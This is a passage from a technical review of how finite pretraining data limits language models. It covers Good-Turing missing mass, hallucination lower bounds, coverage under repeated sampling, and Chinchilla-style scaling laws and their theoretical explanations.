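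Njaradi and colleagues also show a limit of formulas in which the error falls smoothly with *m*. They let the number of measurements grow with the number of samples, whereas Tinati and Tu keep it fixed. When both grow, the strongest direction in the sample carries no information about the true one until the unlabelled sample reaches a critical size. In the standard version of this result, with *p* measurements and one direction whose variance is λ times that of the others, the critical size is *p*/(λ − 1)². For 1,000 measurements and λ = 1.5, pretraining on fewer than 4,000 samples therefore gives essentially no benefit on the downstream task.

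Pretraining data and downstream data may also come from different distributions. Tinati and Tu allow this as long as the ideal features from pretraining can still express the downstream task. Cabannes and colleagues limit the mismatch between altered and original images. In one of their examples, original inputs make up a share δ of the pretraining distribution, and the mismatch can magnify errors by up to a factor of 1/δ. In the model of Njaradi and colleagues, the direction that dominates the pretraining data can differ from both the direction that dominates the downstream inputs and the direction that determines the labels. When these directions differ, part of the signal that the features miss can appear in the fitted weights as a spurious effect.

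The linear final layer is perhaps the least realistic assumption, since developers often fine-tune the whole model. Fine-tuning can repair the features, so the error from pretraining need not persist as labels accumulate. The theory for this is at an early stage. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies very simple networks on linear problems where only a few inputs matter. It shows that when training starts from a pretrained predictor, the solutions gradient descent favours depend on which inputs the predictor already uses and the signs of their weights.

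Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, object to any bound that adds a term in the amount of pretraining data, *m*, to a term in the number of labels, *n*. In such a bound, more pretraining data does not change the rate at which labels reduce the error, but in experiments larger pretrained models have needed fewer labels. Fukuchi et al. propose inserting a small trainable network, called an adapter, between two frozen parts of the pretrained model. If the model has learned to recognise beds in photographs, for example, and the new task is to recognise them in clip art, the adapter might only need to learn how clip art differs from photographs.

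Fukuchi and colleagues prove that if a simpler adapter is enough as *m* grows, the error falls faster with each additional label. They assume this condition rather than deriving it from the pretraining process. Their experiments with image networks and with language models that take in images support the assumption only indirectly. Larger pretrained models worked with shallower adapters, but a larger model has not necessarily been trained on more data.

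## What a finite corpus leaves out: rare facts and rare correct answers

Formulas like those of Tinati and Tu describe an average error that shrinks smoothly as the unlabelled sample grows, but some things take far more data to learn than that average suggests. Every document contains grammar, so a corpus of 10 billion documents is effectively unlimited for learning grammar. But if only one document in 10 billion mentions a fact, and documents are independent, the same corpus has a 37% chance of missing that fact altogether and a 90% chance of missing one that is ten times rarer.

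No single rare fact noticeably affects the average loss, but there are a great many such facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes knowledge in web-scale corpora as following a steep power law, in which most items appear only rarely. Judging how much a corpus leaves out requires the combined probability of everything missing from it.

### The Good-Turing estimate

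The Good-Turing estimate approximates the missing mass, the total probability of everything a sample lacks, as the share of observations that are of things seen only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded four gulls, three herons, a wren, a robin and a kite, three of the ten sightings are of species seen only once, so the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 30%. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

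The estimate works because any one of the ten records, removed at random, can stand in for the next bird. Its species is new to the other nine records only if it appears once in the full list, which is true of three records in ten. Averaged over all possible samples, the share of one-off observations exactly equals the average missing mass of a sample with one fewer observation.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) cite proofs that the estimate is off by about 1/√*m*, ignoring logarithms, where *m* is the number of observations, whatever the distribution. The estimate is very rough with ten birds but accurate to a few thousandths of a percentage point with a billion observations, though it doesn't identify which species are missing.

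Kalai and Vempala doubt that the missing mass vanishes even in a corpus the size of the web, because minutes of public meetings and similar posts are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. They also note that under power laws a constant fraction of distinct items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the Good-Turing estimate divides the number of items seen once by the number of observations, not by the number of distinct items. If half of the distinct facts appear once, the missing mass is about 5% for a million statements containing 100,000 distinct facts, but only 0.5% for 100 million statements containing a million distinct facts. The missing mass stays constant only for kinds of fact where new text adds new facts as fast as it repeats old ones.

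### A lower bound on invented facts

Kalai and Vempala used the missing mass to explain part of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. They consider "arbitrary" facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as what and where a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Comparing numbers does follow a rule, so a model can learn to compare numbers it has never seen together.

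Their setting is deliberately favourable to the model. Every training document is true, contains at most one such fact and is independent of the others, and the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true given the training data. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements to which it gives a probability of one in a million really do make up, on average, a millionth of all statements each. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

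share of invented facts ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*m*.

If a fifth of the training statements are facts that appear only once, the missing mass is about 20%, and a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model has no way to separate out the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. A model that only repeats its training documents makes nothing up, but it gives unseen statements no probability. Its miscalibration is then about 20% or more, and the lower bound on its hallucination rate drops to zero.

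Kalai and Vempala point out that the argument does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to references to publications, which usually appear in many places. Language models are known for inventing references, so these errors need another explanation, such as models being too small to store every title.

### Prompts and the option of not answering

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". They derive it from a link between generating text and classifying it. Suppose there are *E* possible errors and *V* valid outputs. A test set consists half of valid text from the training distribution and half of errors chosen uniformly at random. The language model serves as a classifier, accepting any output to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*. Its error rate when generating text then satisfies

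error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted outputs and their true total probability. The proof is short:

1. Twice the misclassification rate is the share of valid text that the classifier rejects plus the share of all errors that it accepts.
2. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/*E* under the model. The share of errors accepted is therefore no larger than the probability that the model gives them.
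3. The share of valid text rejected is at most δ plus the probability that the model gives to all rejected outputs. These consist of errors and of at most *V* valid outputs, which have a probability of at most 1/*E* each.
4. Adding the two shares gives the model's total probability of producing an error, plus *V*/*E* and δ.

When facts follow no pattern, no classifier can do better than chance on the ones it has not seen, and the error rate has to be high. For questions with a single correct answer chosen at random, and with a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and colleagues prove that

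error rate ≥ share of one-off questions − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *m*)/√*m* − δ,

where *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. This matters for birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each. The third term of the 2023 bound would be 300/364, or 0.82, leaving almost nothing, whereas the new term is only 0.005. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and comes close to the bound. If a fifth of the training examples are birthdays that appear once, the two formulas give:

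| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate if δ = 0 | Error rate that their algorithm achieves, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

A larger sample narrows the range but does not lower the error rate, because a fifth of the birthdays in the example still appear only once.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the accepted outputs too much or too little total probability, rescaling them all would lower its cross-entropy, so training pushes the model towards that correction. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), notes that a perfect predictor trained on infinite error-free data would make none of these errors. In this setting, a calibrated model must invent facts because its training corpus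 is finite.

A finished product need not hallucinate. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never does, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Such a system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but Kalai and colleagues consider that the right trade-off for a model that people consult. They argue that hallucinations persist after further training largely because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and so reward guessing.

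### Where the assumptions are doubtful

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, observe that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines truth only by what the source of the text can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one.

Kalai and Vempala have a second bound, which assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true but not that they are equally common on average. Its correction term grows in proportion to *m*. With one true birthday for every 364 false ones, the bound becomes useless after a few hundred documents, so it can't rule out that a large enough corpus would cure hallucination. Das and Srivastava proved new bounds without this flaw, which depend on how often a model produces statements outside its training data, a property they call innovation. Under the same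 assumptions about unseen statements, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if it makes the model produce fewer statements outside its training data.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also describes science poorly. A chemist can tell that some untested compounds are more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original assumptions leave almost no probability for true new statements. They add a "frontier" of unseen candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If α is 10% and β is 50%, a model working on the frontier can expect between one and nine hallucinations per discovery. Hallucinations and discoveries both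 come from the same missing mass, and the share of the model's output that consists of discoveries is at most about β times the share of one-off facts in training. With these values, if a fifth of the training facts are one-off, discoveries can make up at most about 10% of the output.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. They built training sets of 10,000 examples, varying the share of one-off chemical systems (combinations of elements, such as iron and oxygen) from 0 to 100%, and tested the models on formulas that first appeared in a database after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models rediscovered more of these formulas as the one-off share rose, both with one attempt and with 16. The same happened with models trained to propose edits to DNA sequences. Raising the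 one-off share also raises the number of different systems, so they ran a further experiment with 5,000 systems in every training set, and discoveries still increased with the one-off share.

For new formulas from the same database snapshot as the training data, correct answers and invented ones increased together. Training for three or five epochs instead of one removed the benefit of one-off examples and worsened calibration most when the data contained many such examples. These results come from fine-tuning on narrow tasks, and counting only exact matches with known formulas misses any other valid discovery.

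Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original bound more directly. They trained very simple models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By varying how often records repeated, they raised the share of records that appeared only once from 0 to 100%. The hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%, staying well below the share of one-off records because miscalibration rose too.

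Miao and Kearns deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that repeating a tenth of the pretraining tokens raised the loss on new text. The two findings are compatible because a model can get worse at predicting text in general while producing fewer false facts, so developers cannot judge repetition by loss alone.

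### How often a fact has to appear

A model does not necessarily learn every fact in its pretraining corpus. *RPDR* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Kandpal and others, which found that even large models had trouble memorising facts that rarely appear in pretraining text.

In a more recent study, *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could search the entire training corpus. They studied nanochat, a family of small language models trained only on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. They took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google and 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 most promising pages, kept those that contained the answer, and used another language model to check whether each one actually answered the question. They found at least one such page for 66% of the Google questions and 71% of the Wikipedia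 questions.

They then grouped these questions by the number of pages that answered them. For the models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy without any help more than doubled between questions with one to five such pages and questions with more than 50. The 561-million-parameter models showed no such trend because they could answer almost nothing. On the Google questions whose answers were in the corpus, the share of exact matches was:

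| Parameters | Question only | Question plus a passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.3–0.4% | 2.1–2.8% |
| 1.9 billion | 19.6–19.8% | 46.8–51.6% |
| 2.2 billion | 23.9–25.0% | 47.9–50.3% |

Even the best of these models failed on three quarters of the questions whose answers were in its corpus. The Good-Turing estimate therefore captures only part of the problem, because it counts a fact as known after one appearance. A small model may need dozens of appearances, and the number depends on the model's size. When the answer was not in the corpus, a 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 0.8% of the Google questions correctly.

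Putting a relevant passage in the prompt reduced but did not remove the advantage of common facts. The experiment is observational, so some of the trend may arise because common facts are also easier to ask about. The counts are also rough, because a search limited to 100 pages cannot distinguish a fact with 100 mentions from one with 10,000.

How often a fact appears in the training data only partly predicts whether a model retains it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked what a model knew every 20,000 training steps and counted the passages in each interval that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer. The model recalled frequent facts better overall, but it forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared one to ten times.

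Larger models do better overall but have the same weakness. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B wrote short biographies, and a smaller share of its claims was correct for obscure people than for well-known ones. Badhe and colleagues conclude in their survey that scaling has improved average performance but failures on rare knowledge persist.

### Rare correct answers and repeated attempts

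Giving a little probability to many unseen statements is a nuisance when a user reads a single answer. It can be valuable when someone draws many answers and has a way to check them, for instance by running a program against tests. What matters then is whether the model gives a correct answer enough probability for it to turn up within *K* attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile,

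Cov_*K* = probability that π(*y*|*x*)/π̂(*y*|*x*) ≥ *K*.

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the model. The coverage profile is the share of answers whose probability under the model is at most 1/*K* of their probability under π, so a lower value means better coverage.

Suppose that each prompt has one correct answer, which π always gives. If the model gives that answer with probability 1 in 20 on one prompt and 1 in 2,000 on another, 100 samples will include it 99.4% of the time on the first prompt and 4.9% of the time on the second. With *K* = 100, the coverage profile counts the first prompt as a success and the second as a failure. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, this profile determines how far best-of-*K* sampling (drawing *K* answers and keeping the best) falls short, assuming a checker that always recognises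 a correct answer.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π̂), whereas the coverage profile records how often this logarithm is at least ln *K*. An average limits how often a quantity can be large, which gives

Cov_*K* ≤ KL / ln(*K*/e).

Dividing *K* by e allows for answers that the model makes too likely, which lower the average. In numbers:

| KL divergence of a whole answer | *K* = 16 | *K* = 100 | *K* = 10,000 | *K* = 1 million |
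|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 nat | 56% | 28% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 10 nats | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee | 78% |

The KL divergence here is measured over the whole answer, so it adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, it is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 10 nats for a 1,000-token answer. The bound guarantees a coverage profile of at most 10% only with about 60,000 attempts for the short answer and about 7 × 10^43 for the long one. If long answers really needed that many attempts, repeated sampling would be infeasible for them.

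### Why coverage can be good when KL divergence is not

Chen and colleagues use a biased coin to explain why the bound is often too pessimistic. Suppose the coin lands heads once in 1,000 flips on average, and a learner sees 500 flips. There is a 61% chance that none of them is heads. The best-fitting model then gives heads a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, like the population loss of the copying model whose training data lacked "bowl". But the model underestimates only the probability of heads, which comes up 0.1% of the time, so its coverage profile is just 0.001 for every *K*. With 20,000 flips, the learner would almost certainly estimate the frequency of heads to within a factor of two, and the coverage profile would be zero.

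Their main theorem extends this to any set of candidate models that includes the true distribution. It concerns the candidate that gives the *m* training answers the highest probability, which is what minimising cross-entropy finds. Leaving out constants, with probability at least 1 − δ (a failure probability here, unrelated to calibration),

Cov_*K* ≤ (1/ln *K*) × (ln *F*/*m* + ε) + (ln *G* + ln(1/δ))/*m*.

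*F* and *G* are the sizes of two shortlists of models, like the covers in earlier results. For every candidate, the fine shortlist of *F* models must include one whose log-probabilities match the candidate's to within ε, and ε can be chosen to make the bound as small as possible. The coarse shortlist of *G* models only needs a match to within a multiple of ln *K*. The coarse term accounts for outcomes like the unseen heads, which no learner could have information about.

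The proof relies on cross-entropy's severe penalty for confident mistakes. If a candidate gives 5% of answers probabilities at least 1,000 times too low, about 500 of 10,000 training answers will be affected. Each adds at least 6.9 nats to the candidate's loss compared with the true distribution, or about 3,450 nats altogether. The candidate may by chance have a lower loss than the true distribution on the remaining answers, but only by a limited amount, so another candidate will fit the data better. The argument does not require the model's KL divergence to be small, or even finite.

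Coverage therefore improves faster than cross-entropy in the sense that its bound depends much less on answer length. Chen and colleagues compare the two for simple next-token predictors with fixed features. Even with a single parameter, any learner that picks one of these predictors can face a case where, with a probability of at least 25%, its KL divergence is at least *H*/(4*m*) for answers of *H* tokens. The corresponding bound on the coverage profile also shrinks roughly as 1/*m*, but *H* appears only inside a logarithm. Lengthening answers from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies the KL bound by 100 but changes the coverage bound only modestly. Part of the coverage bound also shrinks as *K* grows.

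This advantage holds for the best-fitting model, which ordinary training may not find. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which the coverage profile does grow with the length of the answer when training uses a single pass of gradient descent with a constant step size. Some prompts produce very large gradients, which force small steps, so other prompts take too long to learn. Normalising the gradients limits the influence of the large ones and removes the dependence on length.

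They also trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task where they could calculate both the KL divergence and the coverage profile. The final KL divergence rose in proportion to answer length, while the coverage profile did not change. During training, the KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well for small *K*, but coverage was the better predictor for large *K*. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one for repeated sampling, and comparing checkpoints in a tournament identified a better one. This fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that models with the same pretraining loss can differ downstream. Neither the coverage profile nor the KL divergence can be measured directly on natural text, although the tournament needs only samples.

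### What reinforcement learning has to work with

Good coverage of the corpus is useful only if the corpus contains good answers. Chen and colleagues assume that the data distribution gives correct answers with some minimum probability. If that probability is 10% and the model's coverage profile at *K*/10 is ε, the shortfall with about *K* attempts can be as large as 10ε. The theorem gives no guarantee for kinds of problems that have no correct answers in the corpus.

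After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make answers that pass a check more likely, but this training has nothing to reward until the model produces a correct answer. A model with a 1% chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt has a 47% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. If its chance on each attempt is one in a million, the chance of at least one correct answer falls to 0.006%.

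Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining supplied. Chen and colleagues support a close link between the two by citing 2025 work by Yue and others and by Wu and others, in which a model's success with best-of-*K* sampling strongly predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. This is a correlation, and Chen and colleagues say the need for coverage in reinforcement learning is "less well understood" than its role in best-of-*K* sampling.

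Models can produce correct answers that their pretraining corpus does not contain. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models that found formulas nobody had recorded when pretraining ended. They also mention that frontier models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and to a result on the equations of fluid flow. These cases do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because a pretrained model can also combine familiar steps in a new order.

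The question is hard to settle because the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the proof 12% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. Given 100 attempts, the model would almost certainly fail before reinforcement learning and almost certainly succeed after it. Given a million attempts, the pretrained model would have a 61% chance of finding the proof, so reinforcement learning would seem to have added much less.

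## How loss falls as the amount of data grows

Average loss is a poor guide to rare facts and rare correct answers, but researchers can measure it precisely, so it offers the most direct evidence of how much error comes from training on a finite corpus. They train similar models on larger and larger samples, plot the loss, and fit a formula, known as a scaling law, to the curve. The loss that the curve approaches as data grows without limit is its asymptote. The distance between the curve and its asymptote estimates the error we ignore when we assume infinite data.

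### From grammar checking to Chinchilla

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tried to improve a grammar checker by adding training data before designing new algorithms. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so no one had to label it by hand. They trained four simple learners on 1 million to 1 billion words, and the largest training set was a thousand times the size of any previously used for this task. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data and did not level off. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Adding text that the learners had labelled themselves helped much less, with accuracy peaking at 83.4% and then declining.

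In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) ran a much broader test on neural networks, using about 50 years of processor time. They trained models on repeatedly doubled samples, adjusted the model size each time, and measured the error on a fixed validation set. In all four fields they studied, the error followed a power law: it was proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative power, whose size is called the exponent.

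| Task | What they measured | Exponent | Reduction when data doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 4% |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 6% |
| Translation | Error per token | 0.128 | 8% |
| Speech recognition | Error per character | 0.299 | 19% |
| Image classification | Share of wrong top guesses | 0.309 | 19% |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Two quite different types of network had almost the same exponent for word prediction. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The power law did not hold for very small samples. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image classifiers did little better than guessing.

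Kaplan and colleagues extended this to transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and to datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When a large model was trained on *U* distinct tokens until its test loss stopped falling, the loss was about (5.4 × 10^13/*U*)^0.095, so doubling *U* reduced it by 6.4%. They saw no overfitting on the full corpus except in their largest models, so they used it as a stand-in for infinite data. They estimated that a model with *N* parameters needs at least 5,000 × *N*^0.74 tokens to keep its loss within about 2% of the loss with infinite data, which is 23 billion tokens for a billion parameters.

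Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should use most of it for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed, after training models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They attributed the difference partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller.

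Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

### What each term means

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

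*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, which should correspond to the entropy of the text. The model term, *A*/*N*^α, is the added loss from having only *N* parameters, and the data term, *B*/*D*^β, is the added loss from training on only *D* tokens. As *D* grows without limit, the data term approaches zero and the loss approaches *E* + *A*/*N*^α.

In single-pass training, each additional token provides both new information and more training. The data term therefore combines the extra loss from having a finite sample with the extra loss from stopping training early, and setting it to zero means assuming unlimited training as well as unlimited text.

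The published data exponent is 0.28 (0.2849 before rounding). Doubling the data therefore reduces the data term by about 18% (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82). The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage, because the other two terms do not change.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that these constants did not fit the data well. They recovered 245 of the original runs from a published chart by reading each point's position and colour, left out five outliers, and refitted the formula. One cause of the poor fit was rounding. Using a data exponent of 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other cause was that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. The original confidence intervals had been a warning sign, because intervals that narrow would have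 required about 600,000 training runs.

The following table applies both sets of constants to a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model term | 0.36 (α = 0.339) | 0.36 (α = 0.348) |
| Data term | 0.48 (β = 0.285) | 0.36 (β = 0.366) |
| Total loss, in nats | 2.53 | 2.53 |
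| Loss with infinite data | 2.05 | 2.17 |
| Share of the data term that doubling the data removes | 18% | 22% |
| Tokens needed to reduce the data term to 0.02 nats | 1,400 trillion | 52 trillion |

The two fits predict the same loss for this model, but their predictions for infinite data differ by 0.12 nats. Their estimates of how much data is needed to get close to that limit differ even more. For the data term to be at most 0.02 nats, around 1% of the total loss, the original constants require 27 times as many tokens as the refit. Both estimates also extrapolate to at least 100 times as much data as the largest run used. Scaling laws are much more reliable for predicting the loss of the next, somewhat larger run than for estimating the loss with infinite data.

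The exponents of 0.28 to 0.37 are not directly comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, because their formula has no *E* and so describes the whole loss, including the part that can never be removed. With the refitted constants, doubling the data for a very large model would lower its total loss by 8% at a billion tokens and by 4.5% at 10 billion. Kaplan and colleagues' 6.4% lies between these figures, so the two formulas roughly agree over the range of data in their study, but they clearly differ at a trillion tokens.

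Other researchers have questioned the formula itself. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that general-purpose regression methods fit the Chinchilla runs better, and that the fit improves if one exponent varies with model size. *Skaling* (2026), which combines elements of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas, roughly halves the error on a large published set of runs, including when extrapolating to more tokens. But for the most distant extrapolations on the full set, it is barely better than Chinchilla's formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of fitting methods, makes recommendations but warns that following them does not guarantee a good fit.

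### Dividing compute between model and data

A training run costs about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed compute budget *C*, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best division follows from the formula:

1. Make the model 1% larger and the number of tokens 1% smaller, which leaves *C* unchanged.
2. The model term falls by about α% of its value, and the data term rises by about β% of its value.
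3. At the best division these changes cancel, so α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β.
4. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) and solving for *N* gives *N* = *G*(*C*/6)^(β/(α+β)), where *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β)). The number of tokens is then *D* = (1/*G*)(*C*/6)^(α/(α+β)).

When α and β are about equal, the best model size and number of training tokens both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' advice would have made the model about 29 times as large but increased the data only about 3.5-fold.

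For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the original constants give 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. This model size is close to that of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues chose using two other methods that do not rely on this formula. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the same runs with the exponents fixed in advance and gets about 36 tokens per parameter.

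These estimates can differ so much because, for a fixed compute budget, loss changes very little near the optimal model size. With the refitted constants and Gopher's compute budget, halving the model size from the optimum and doubling the data raises the loss by only 0.005 nats.

Step 3 also determines how much of the avoidable loss comes from each term. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) points out that the data term's share equals α/(α+β), the exponent with which the optimal number of tokens grows with compute. This is 49% with the refitted constants and 54% with the original ones. About half of a compute-optimal model's avoidable loss therefore comes from having finite data, however large the compute budget and even if the model never sees the same text twice.

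Many current models are closer to that limit because developers train them for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model costs less to run, so additional training can pay for itself when many people will use the model. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 4,500 per parameter. The refitted constants would give it a data term of 0.02 nats and a model term of 0.17, so limited data would account for only about 12% of its avoidable loss. This estimate is rough because the constants come from a different corpus and much shorter training runs.

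### Learning rarer and rarer things

Why should loss follow a power law at all? One explanation starts from the long tail of rare facts. In Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), each example contains one item, and the learner answers correctly if it has seen that item before. As *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) restates the theory, the expected error after *D* examples is

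Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*D*,

where *p* is the probability of each item and the sum runs over all items. This is exactly the average missing mass that the Good-Turing estimate approximates. Suppose that the *k*-th most common item has a probability proportional to *k*^−(1+*s*). The error can then be worked out roughly as follows:

1. The learner has probably seen an item if its expected number of appearances is at least one. This holds down to a rank proportional to *D*^(1/(1+*s*)).
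2. The total probability of all items beyond rank *n* is proportional to *n*^−*s*.
3. Combining the two gives an error proportional to *D*^(−*s*/(1+*s*)).

With *s* = 1, a hundred times as much data lets the learner know items ten times further down the list and cuts the error to a tenth. An *s* of 0.4 gives an exponent of 0.286, close to the published Chinchilla value. Simulations in *Learning Curve Theory* produced exponents close to the predicted ones.

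In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to skills as well as facts. They assume that a model learns each skill all at once, after seeing enough examples. To test this, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some more frequent than others. Solving each puzzle meant determining whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The number of puzzles learned grew with the data roughly as predicted. The loss fell faster than predicted when *s* was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this was because they stopped training before the networks had learned every puzzle they could.

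The theory also links the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to *N*, which makes α equal to *s* and β equal to α/(1+α). The original α of 0.339 gives a predicted β of 0.253, compared with a fitted value of 0.285. Michaud and colleagues noted that this was slightly better than assuming equal exponents, although they considered the evidence across studies too messy to decide. The later refit fits equal exponents better. Its α of 0.348 implies a β of 0.258, but the fitted β was 0.366, much closer to α. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps, and proposes an alternative in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal.

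The pattern is also less clear in real text than in the puzzles. Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across language models of increasing size and found that the loss on most of them fell at several sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that predicting such a token draws on several skills.

### Filling in a surface

A geometric explanation treats inputs as points on a surface, or manifold, with *d* dimensions. A learner has to fill in the gaps between known points. Halving those gaps takes four times as many points when *d* is 2, but about 10^15 times as many when *d* is 50. If the error depends on some power of the gap size, it falls as a power of the number of points, with an exponent proportional to 1/*d*.

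*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) develops this for the number of parameters, where a network with more parameters can divide the surface into smaller pieces. It predicts that α is at least about 4/*d*. In one case, the measured α implied that *d* was at least 53, and a direct estimate found it was 90 or more. This satisfies the inequality, which is too loose to predict an exponent.

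An α of 4/53, or about 0.075, is nearly the value that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models without subtracting the unavoidable loss *E*. The refitted Chinchilla α of 0.348 would imply a minimum of only 12 dimensions. Any test of this theory therefore depends heavily on whether the scaling law includes *E*.

### Deriving the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of a corpus. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them. This correlation falls approximately as the power law *n*^−*r*. The second is how much the uncertainty about the next token falls when a predictor can use the previous *n* tokens. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls approximately as *n*^−γ.

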